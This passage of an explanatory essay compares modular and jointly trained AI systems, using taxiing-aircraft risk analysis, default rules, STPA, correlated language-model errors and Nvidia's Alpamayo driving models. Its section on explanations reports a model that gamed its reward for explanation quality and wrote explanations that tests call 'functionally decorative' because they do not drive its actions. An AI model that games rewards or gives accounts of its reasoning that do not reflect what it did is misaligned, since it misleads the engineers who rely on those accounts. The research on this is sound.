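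*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies communication breakdowns in more detail, but it covers only runs that ended in a wrong answer and so lacks a comparison with successful runs. If agents ignore another agent's message in 30% of failed runs and also in 30% of successful ones, ignored messages may not cause the failures. Researchers could test this by correcting one message in a failed run and letting the agents continue, as Nushi and colleagues did with the captioning system's modules. They would need to repeat each run several times with and without the correction, because agents can give different answers to the same input.

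## Ways to design the whole system, and how they compare

Correcting a message in a failed run, as proposed above for groups of agents, helps engineers find a fault, but only after it has done damage. Engineers can also try to prevent such faults when they design the system, by writing contracts between modules, setting rules for settling conflicts, passing uncertainty between modules, or searching for commands that would be unsafe even if every part worked. A more basic choice is whether to train the parts separately.

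### Contracts and the taxiing aircraft

A *contract* states what a module guarantees about its output if its input meets certain assumptions. Unlike a full specification, it can guarantee a rate, such as finding at least 93% of trucks in daylight, without determining whether each output is correct. Engineers then check whether one module's guarantee covers what the next module assumes. In the bridge example, the causal estimate assumes the same detection rate on open and closed days. A daylight guarantee doesn't cover that assumption because closures shift truck traffic to the night, so engineers would see the mismatch before running the system.

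A module either satisfies a contract of this kind or breaks it. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* that such contracts cannot measure how safe a system is when a module breaks its contract, which learned modules often do. An alternative is to use measured error rates instead of contracts.

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) does this for an experimental Boeing system that steers aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. A network called TaxiNet uses a camera image to estimate how far the plane is from the line and which way it is heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer, and the plane's new position determines the next image. The system fails if the plane strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than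 35 degrees away from it.

The network is too large, and the possible images too varied, for an exact analysis. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced camera and network with a table of the errors TaxiNet made on 11,108 test images. These are the counts for heading:

| Actual heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 |
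| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 |

When the plane is heading straight, TaxiNet reports this correctly with probability 67.5% (4,748 ÷ 7,035) and reports "left" with probability 30.4%. A second table gives the corresponding probabilities for distance from the line. Păsăreanu and colleagues combined these probabilities with simple rules for the controller and the plane's movement, then used a program called a probabilistic model checker to calculate how likely the plane is to reach a failure within a given number of steps.

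The risk in the first two steps can be calculated by hand from their model. A plane that starts on the line and heading straight has a 27% chance of an unnecessary right turn, mostly because TaxiNet outputs "left" and the controller corrects for it. That turn leaves the plane to the right of the line and heading right, where it has a 3.7% chance of being turned right again, past the 35-degree limit. The risk of failure by the second step is therefore about 0.27 × 0.037, or 1%. Two wrong left turns are far less likely, because TaxiNet almost never misclassifies a plane that is heading left. An overall heading accuracy of 70% would not show this difference.

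Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a guard, a set of rules that uses the network's internal values to predict when an estimate will be badly wrong. If an image fails the check, the system takes another, and after several failures in a row it stops. About 82% of the images passed, and heading accuracy on those rose from 70% to 76%. The calculated risk of failure also fell, but for planes slightly right of the line, the accuracy of the distance estimate dropped from 66% to 63%.

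### The same aircraft in the dark

These results assume that the test images represent the conditions in which the plane will operate. Watson and colleagues split the images by lighting and found that TaxiNet estimated heading correctly in 91% of bright images and 54% of dark ones. They then calculated the worst-case risk of failure over 40 steps for a plane with at least a 90% chance of starting on the line and heading straight. It was 3.0% in bright light and 55.1% in the dark. Pooling the images, as the earlier analysis did, gave 30.7%, which is far from the risk in either condition.

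They also devised a contract for stretches of taxiway when nobody knows in which order light and dark will come. Suppose that a plane starting within certain limits has at most a chance ε of failing during one stretch and, if it does not fail, finishes within the same limits. If this holds in both light and dark, the chance of failing somewhere in k stretches is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

If ε is 1%, the risk over ten stretches is at most 9.6%. The stretches need not be independent for this bound to hold, unlike in the earlier case where multiplying success rates proved unreliable, because the limit on ε applies to every permitted starting position.

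The model still assumes that errors within each stretch are independent. It draws a new error from the table at every step, whereas real glare could last for ten images and cause the same mistake ten times, pushing the plane further off the line. It also reduces the taxiway to five positions and three headings. Its percentages are useful for comparing conditions and finding weak points, but they are not estimates of how often a real aircraft would leave the taxiway.

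### Isolation and default rules

Contracts cover only the needs that somebody has thought of, so Kästner and colleagues recommend isolation and default rules for unforeseen conflicts. Android, for example, isolates apps so that one cannot read another's files or internal state. Apps can exchange messages only through channels that the system controls and can block. Complete isolation is rarely an option, however, because modules have to exchange something to be useful to one another.

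A default rule determines in advance what happens when modules conflict. If several apps can play a video, Android prompts the user to choose one. In a car, the cruise control, the emergency braking and the map may each output a different speed, and the car can always use the lowest. Engineers can write such a rule without knowing why the modules conflict or which modules will be added later. Kästner and colleagues call such rules very successful in several fields, based on earlier work on telephones and cars, but give no measurements.

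The lowest-speed rule protects against a module that misses a danger, but it causes more false alarms. Suppose five modules each wrongly propose a stop in one decision out of 1,000, independently. The car then receives a false stop command in about five decisions out of 1,000, or about once every 20 seconds at ten decisions a second. Averaging the proposals would smooth out the false alarms, but if one module proposes 0 km/h because of a pedestrian and another proposes 50 km/h, the average of 25 km/h would not stop the car.

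The slowest choice isn't always the safest either. Stopping on a level crossing, for instance, can be more dangerous than driving on. The Cruise taxi that dragged a pedestrian was also following a default, since pulling over is normally the safe response to a collision. Engineers therefore have to write such rules for one kind of task and look for situations in which they do harm. They can also train a module to settle conflicts, like the caption ranker, but then nobody can read the rule beforehand.

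### Passing on uncertainty

TaxiNet's controller receives one heading and treats it as correct. In the error table, the plane was heading left in 46% of the 4,360 test images that TaxiNet labelled "left", straight in 49% and right in 5%. If the interface passed on these three probabilities, the controller could wait for a second image before turning. If that image were also labelled "left", and its error were independent of the first image's, the probability that the plane was heading left would rise to 74%.

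A later causal module can also average such probabilities instead of rounding them, which reduced the bias in the ant experiment. A planner can slow down when two readings of a scene are about equally likely. Kästner and colleagues note that probabilistic reasoning is compatible with specifications, so engineers can state clearly how the uncertainty of one part should affect the next.

All this depends on the probabilities being right. The 46% figure comes from a collection in which most planes were heading straight and the light was mixed. It would be different at night or when planes are turning. Two images taken a moment apart also tend to share errors, so the second adds less information than the calculation assumes. A confident but badly calibrated module could do more harm by passing on probabilities than by passing on a plain label, because later modules would give its errors more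 weight.

Computation is another obstacle. If ten modules each pass on five alternatives, there are nearly ten million combinations. This kind of difficulty arose even with the small taxiing model. Păsăreanu and colleagues could calculate a failure probability over 30 steps in less than a tenth of a second, but when they added a confidence interval to account for the limited number of test images, they could not get beyond four steps in two hours.

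### Unsafe commands from working parts

*System-theoretic process analysis* (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from the harm to be avoided instead of from the modules. Analysts first list the losses and the dangerous states that could lead to them. For a taxiing aircraft, one such state is leaving the taxiway. They then draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives commands, what those commands act on, and what information comes back. For every command, they use four prompts to identify the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.

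| Prompt | Unsafe command |
|---|---|
| Not given when needed | The plane is near the edge and the controller does not turn it back |
| Given when harmful | The plane is heading right and the controller turns it further right |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The controller corrects a position that the plane has already left |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The controller keeps turning after the plane is straight |

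Finally, the analysts look for ways in which each unsafe command could come about. The camera might be broken, or it might work while the controller acts on an old image. The advantage over methods that begin with a list of broken parts is that this analysis also covers accidents in which nothing broke. In the Tempe crash, for example, Uber's software withheld braking for one second because its designers had programmed it to. An analyst could have found this problem by asking when withholding the brakes would be unsafe, and would then have had to ask how the operator would know to brake.

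STPA can include people, companies and regulators in the control structure, which a table of errors cannot. But it produces a list, not a probability, and the list depends on what the analysts know. For example, they would have to know that TaxiNet confuses "straight" with "left" far more often than with "right" to see which wrong turn deserves attention. They must also judge which of many possible scenarios to guard against. Explaining a known accident is a weak test of the method, because the analyst already knows where to look. A stronger test would be to give several teams a system with hidden design faults, have some use STPA and others a different method, and count the faults each team finds in the same number of hours.

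### Symbolic seams

Contracts, default rules and limits on uncertainty all need a place in the software. The symbolic seams that Schuler and colleagues proposed in 2026, the checkpoints between modules described at the start, would provide one. They write a seam as

φ = ⟨T_in, T_out, C⁽ᵛ⁾, S_trace⟩,

where T_in and T_out are the kinds of data allowed in and out, C⁽ᵛ⁾ is version v of the rules, and S_trace is the form in which the seam records each decision.

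Their hypothetical office assistant shows what seams are for. Suppose the company introduces a new approval rule for purchases. If the assistant is a single trained model, the company may have to retrain it and test everything again. If the rule is in a language model's instructions, somebody has to edit the text without knowing what else will change. With seams, the company would install a new version of the rules, run tests at the affected seam and go back to the old version if something went wrong. It could replace a module in the same way, provided the new one met the same declared requirements.

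Schuler and colleagues do not test this in their paper. For future evaluation, they suggest measuring how far the effects of a change spread, how much checking it requires and how often it breaks a contract. They also concede that joint training can perform better, because it uses the dependencies that seams are meant to limit.

The depth-estimation experiment is evidence that a seam may not contain the effects of changing a module. A seam that checked only the format and the average error would have accepted the new module, even though the module made car detection worse. It would have rejected the module only if someone had set a limit on errors for distant objects. Seams could enforce such a limit, but engineers still have to discover the need for it by testing the whole system.

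### The cases for separate and joint training

The argument for separate modules is that engineers can inspect intermediate results, such as a list of detected pedestrians, test each module by itself, and install a second one in case the first fails. Kästner and colleagues add two reasons specific to machine learning. Dividing the system lets designers build in what they know about the task and reuse models trained on other data. Software is usually divided because people cannot keep a large program in mind, but that reason does not apply to a learning algorithm.

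The argument for joint training is that a hand-designed interface discards information before anyone knows whether a later module will need it. For example, a box labelled "pedestrian" does not show that the person is looking over her shoulder. If a single network maps camera images to steering, training can preserve whatever information improves the driving. Nvidia makes this argument in *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) and describes an industry shift from modular to jointly trained driving systems. It concedes that jointly trained systems remain fragile in rare and dangerous situations, for which there are few training examples.

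### Redundancy and shared errors

A second module is a good safeguard only if it does not repeat the first one's mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong options. In a second dataset, with 349 models and usually more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% expected by chance.

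Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. But more accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and architectures differed. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9% of the cases in which both were wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. Adding a second model from another supplier therefore doesn't guarantee that its errors will be independent of the first model's.

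An invented example shows how much this can matter. Two models each answer 10% of questions wrongly, and a system raises an alarm when they disagree. If their errors are independent and they choose at random among three wrong options, both give the same wrong answer in 0.1 × 0.1 × ⅓, or 0.33%, of cases. Now suppose that half of each model's errors fall on questions the other also gets wrong, and that they give the same wrong answer to 60% of those questions. The system then misses an error in 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of cases, nine times as many. It still catches most errors, but redundancy helps much less than the calculation with independent errors suggests.

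The 60% figure measures how often two models agree when both are wrong, not how often both are wrong at the same time. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two accurate models that give the same correct answer are both marked wrong if the key is wrong. This could help explain why accurate models seem to share more errors.

Kim and colleagues did not test cameras or driving modules. A car can combine sensors that work on different principles, such as a camera and a lidar, and darkness affects the camera much more. That difference is a better reason to expect different errors than two language models coming from different companies. But the modules that process the sensor data may share training data, or a map as in Baidu's Apollo, so engineers need to test them on the same scenes and measure the share of dangerous cases that all of them miss.

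### Driving models that write explanations

UniAD, which Hu and colleagues presented in 2023, combined both approaches. It had separate parts for tracking, mapping, predicting movement and planning, but connected them through vectors and trained them together to improve the final plan. In ablations, experiments that leave out one part at a time, planning worked best when the network also learned to predict how other road users would move and which areas they would occupy. This is good evidence that such intermediate tasks are useful in a jointly trained network. The ablations mainly varied which tasks the network learned, so they did not settle whether joint training is better than separate training.

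Alpamayo-R1, Nvidia's driving system, uses written explanations as an intermediate step in planning the car's path. A vision-language model receives images from the front cameras and data on the car's recent movement. It then writes a short text that links a decision to its causes, for example that the car is slowing because another vehicle has reached the junction first. A second network uses the model's internal vectors to produce a path for the next six seconds. Nvidia trained the system on 700,000 video segments with such explanations.

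Nvidia tested whether the explanations helped by training the same starting model on the same segments with and without them. The table gives the average distance in metres between the predicted path and the driver's actual path, for the best of six predictions. Nvidia produced all of these results itself, using its own data.

| Model and test | Path only | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary scenes | 0.971 | 0.955 |
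| 0.5 billion parameters, ordinary scenes, route given | 0.834 | 0.794 |
| 3 billion parameters, ordinary scenes | 0.976 | 0.908 |
| 0.5 billion parameters, difficult scenes, route given | 0.994 | 0.868 |

The gain was largest in difficult scenes, at about 12%. Scoring only the best of six predictions overstates how well every version would work in a car, because a car can follow only one path.

Nvidia also had the models drive in its simulator through 75 difficult scenes of 20 seconds each. The car left the road in 11% of scenes (±2) with explanations and 17% (±3) without them. The rate of close encounters with other road users fell from 4% (±3) to 3% (±2). Nvidia describes this as a 25% reduction, but it could easily be chance. The car drove about as far between incidents that were its fault (0.87 km against 0.86 km). The other vehicles in the simulator followed recorded paths and did not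 react to the car, which makes the test less realistic. Nvidia also reports a successful drive on city streets, but this was a demonstration without a comparison.

Alpamayo-R1 is also less unified than the term "end-to-end" suggests, and Nvidia calls its design modular. While training the network that produces the path, Nvidia blocks the training signal from reaching the vision-language model, which learns about driving separately by predicting paths as a series of symbols. Generating paths with the specialised network instead of these symbols lowered the path error from 0.681 to 0.644 metres and raised the share of comfortable paths from 44% to 97%.

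### Whether the explanation steers the car

An explanation is useful for inspection only if it reflects how the car chose its path. When Nvidia trained its model further and rewarded only good explanations, their score rose from 3.1 to 4.5 out of 5, but the share that matched the car's path fell from 62% to 53%, and the path became slightly less accurate. Also rewarding agreement between the explanation and the path raised the share to 85% and reduced the path error. However, the same rule was used to give the reward and measure the match, so the model may partly have learned to satisfy the rule.

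Even perfect agreement between the text and the path would not show that one affects the other, because the camera image could lead to both, just as ice led to both salt and collisions in the road example. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes the stricter test. If somebody replaces "keep lane" with "turn right" in the model's text, the car must turn right, even though the road ahead suggests otherwise. This is an intervention in Pearl's sense, on the text instead of on the road.

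*CausalDriveBench* (2026) carried out such a test on AlpaMayo-1.5, a later version of Nvidia's model. It inserted explanations that called for emergency braking, turning or hard acceleration in the same scene. The paths were nearly identical, and the paper calls the explanations "functionally decorative". In another model, OpenREAD, the text had a small effect, but only after the testers removed the images. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) proposes a similar test that adds a control, replacing the explanation with meaningless text of the same length. This would show whether a change in the path comes from the text's meaning or merely its presence.

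These findings are compatible with Nvidia's results. Learning to write explanations may have improved the vectors that the path depends on, even if the finished text has little influence. In *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) found signs that explanations and paths rely on partly shared processing when they removed parts of the 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-1.5 to make it smaller. Largely the same parts mattered for both in roughly the first two thirds of the vision-language model's layers, but different parts mattered in the later layers. Keeping only the parts that mattered for the path ruined the explanations, and keeping only those that mattered for the explanations made the path worse.

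Such a text is therefore less useful to an engineer than a list of detected objects in a modular system. If the planner receives only the list, a pedestrian missing from it cannot influence the plan, and correcting the list changes the planner's input. When the text reads "yielding to pedestrian", the car may still be reacting to something else. Inspecting the text would be more reliable if the path network received nothing else, but the car would then lose most of the information that joint training is supposed to preserve.

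### Which comparisons are fair

A fair comparison of designs would use the same data, computing power and task for each. The available comparisons only partly do this.

| Comparison | The same in both | Different besides the feature of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo-R1 with and without explanations | Starting model, video segments, task | Extra labels; more computation for each decision |
| Alpamayo-R1 with path symbols or a path network | Task | An additional network |
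| Alpamayo-R1's design with 0.5 or 7 billion parameters | Video segments, training settings, task | The vision encoder as well as the size |
| UniAD with and without intermediate tasks | Driving data, final task | Extra labels; size of the network |
| NS-DR and Aloe on CLEVRER | Task | Labels, training tasks and architecture |

None of these compares a modular driving system with a jointly trained one that had equal resources. Nvidia's baselines, for instance, are versions of its own model. The first row comes closest to a controlled experiment, but it tests the value of explanations rather than modules.

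Comparisons between designs are hard to interpret when model size and training data also differ. In Nvidia's tests, increasing the model from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters reduced the path error by 11%, and increasing the training set from 100,000 to 2 million video segments reduced it by 14%, after allowing for early stopping on the small set. Both effects are about as large as the best result for explanations. If a company compares its new, large, jointly trained model with an older, smaller modular system, a difference of this size is weak evidence about the design.

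Researchers could compare the designs directly by training three copies of the same set of parts with the same footage, labels and computing budget. In the first copy, each part would learn its own task, and the parts would exchange lists of objects with probabilities. The second would use the same lists, but its parts would be trained jointly to improve the driving. The third would also be trained jointly, but its parts would exchange vectors instead of lists. Comparing the first two would show the effect of joint training, and comparing the last two would show the effect of the information the lists leave out. Testers could then run all three on the same difficult scenes, including people crossing away from a crosswalk, and count all the failures and how many of them an engineer can trace to a cause.
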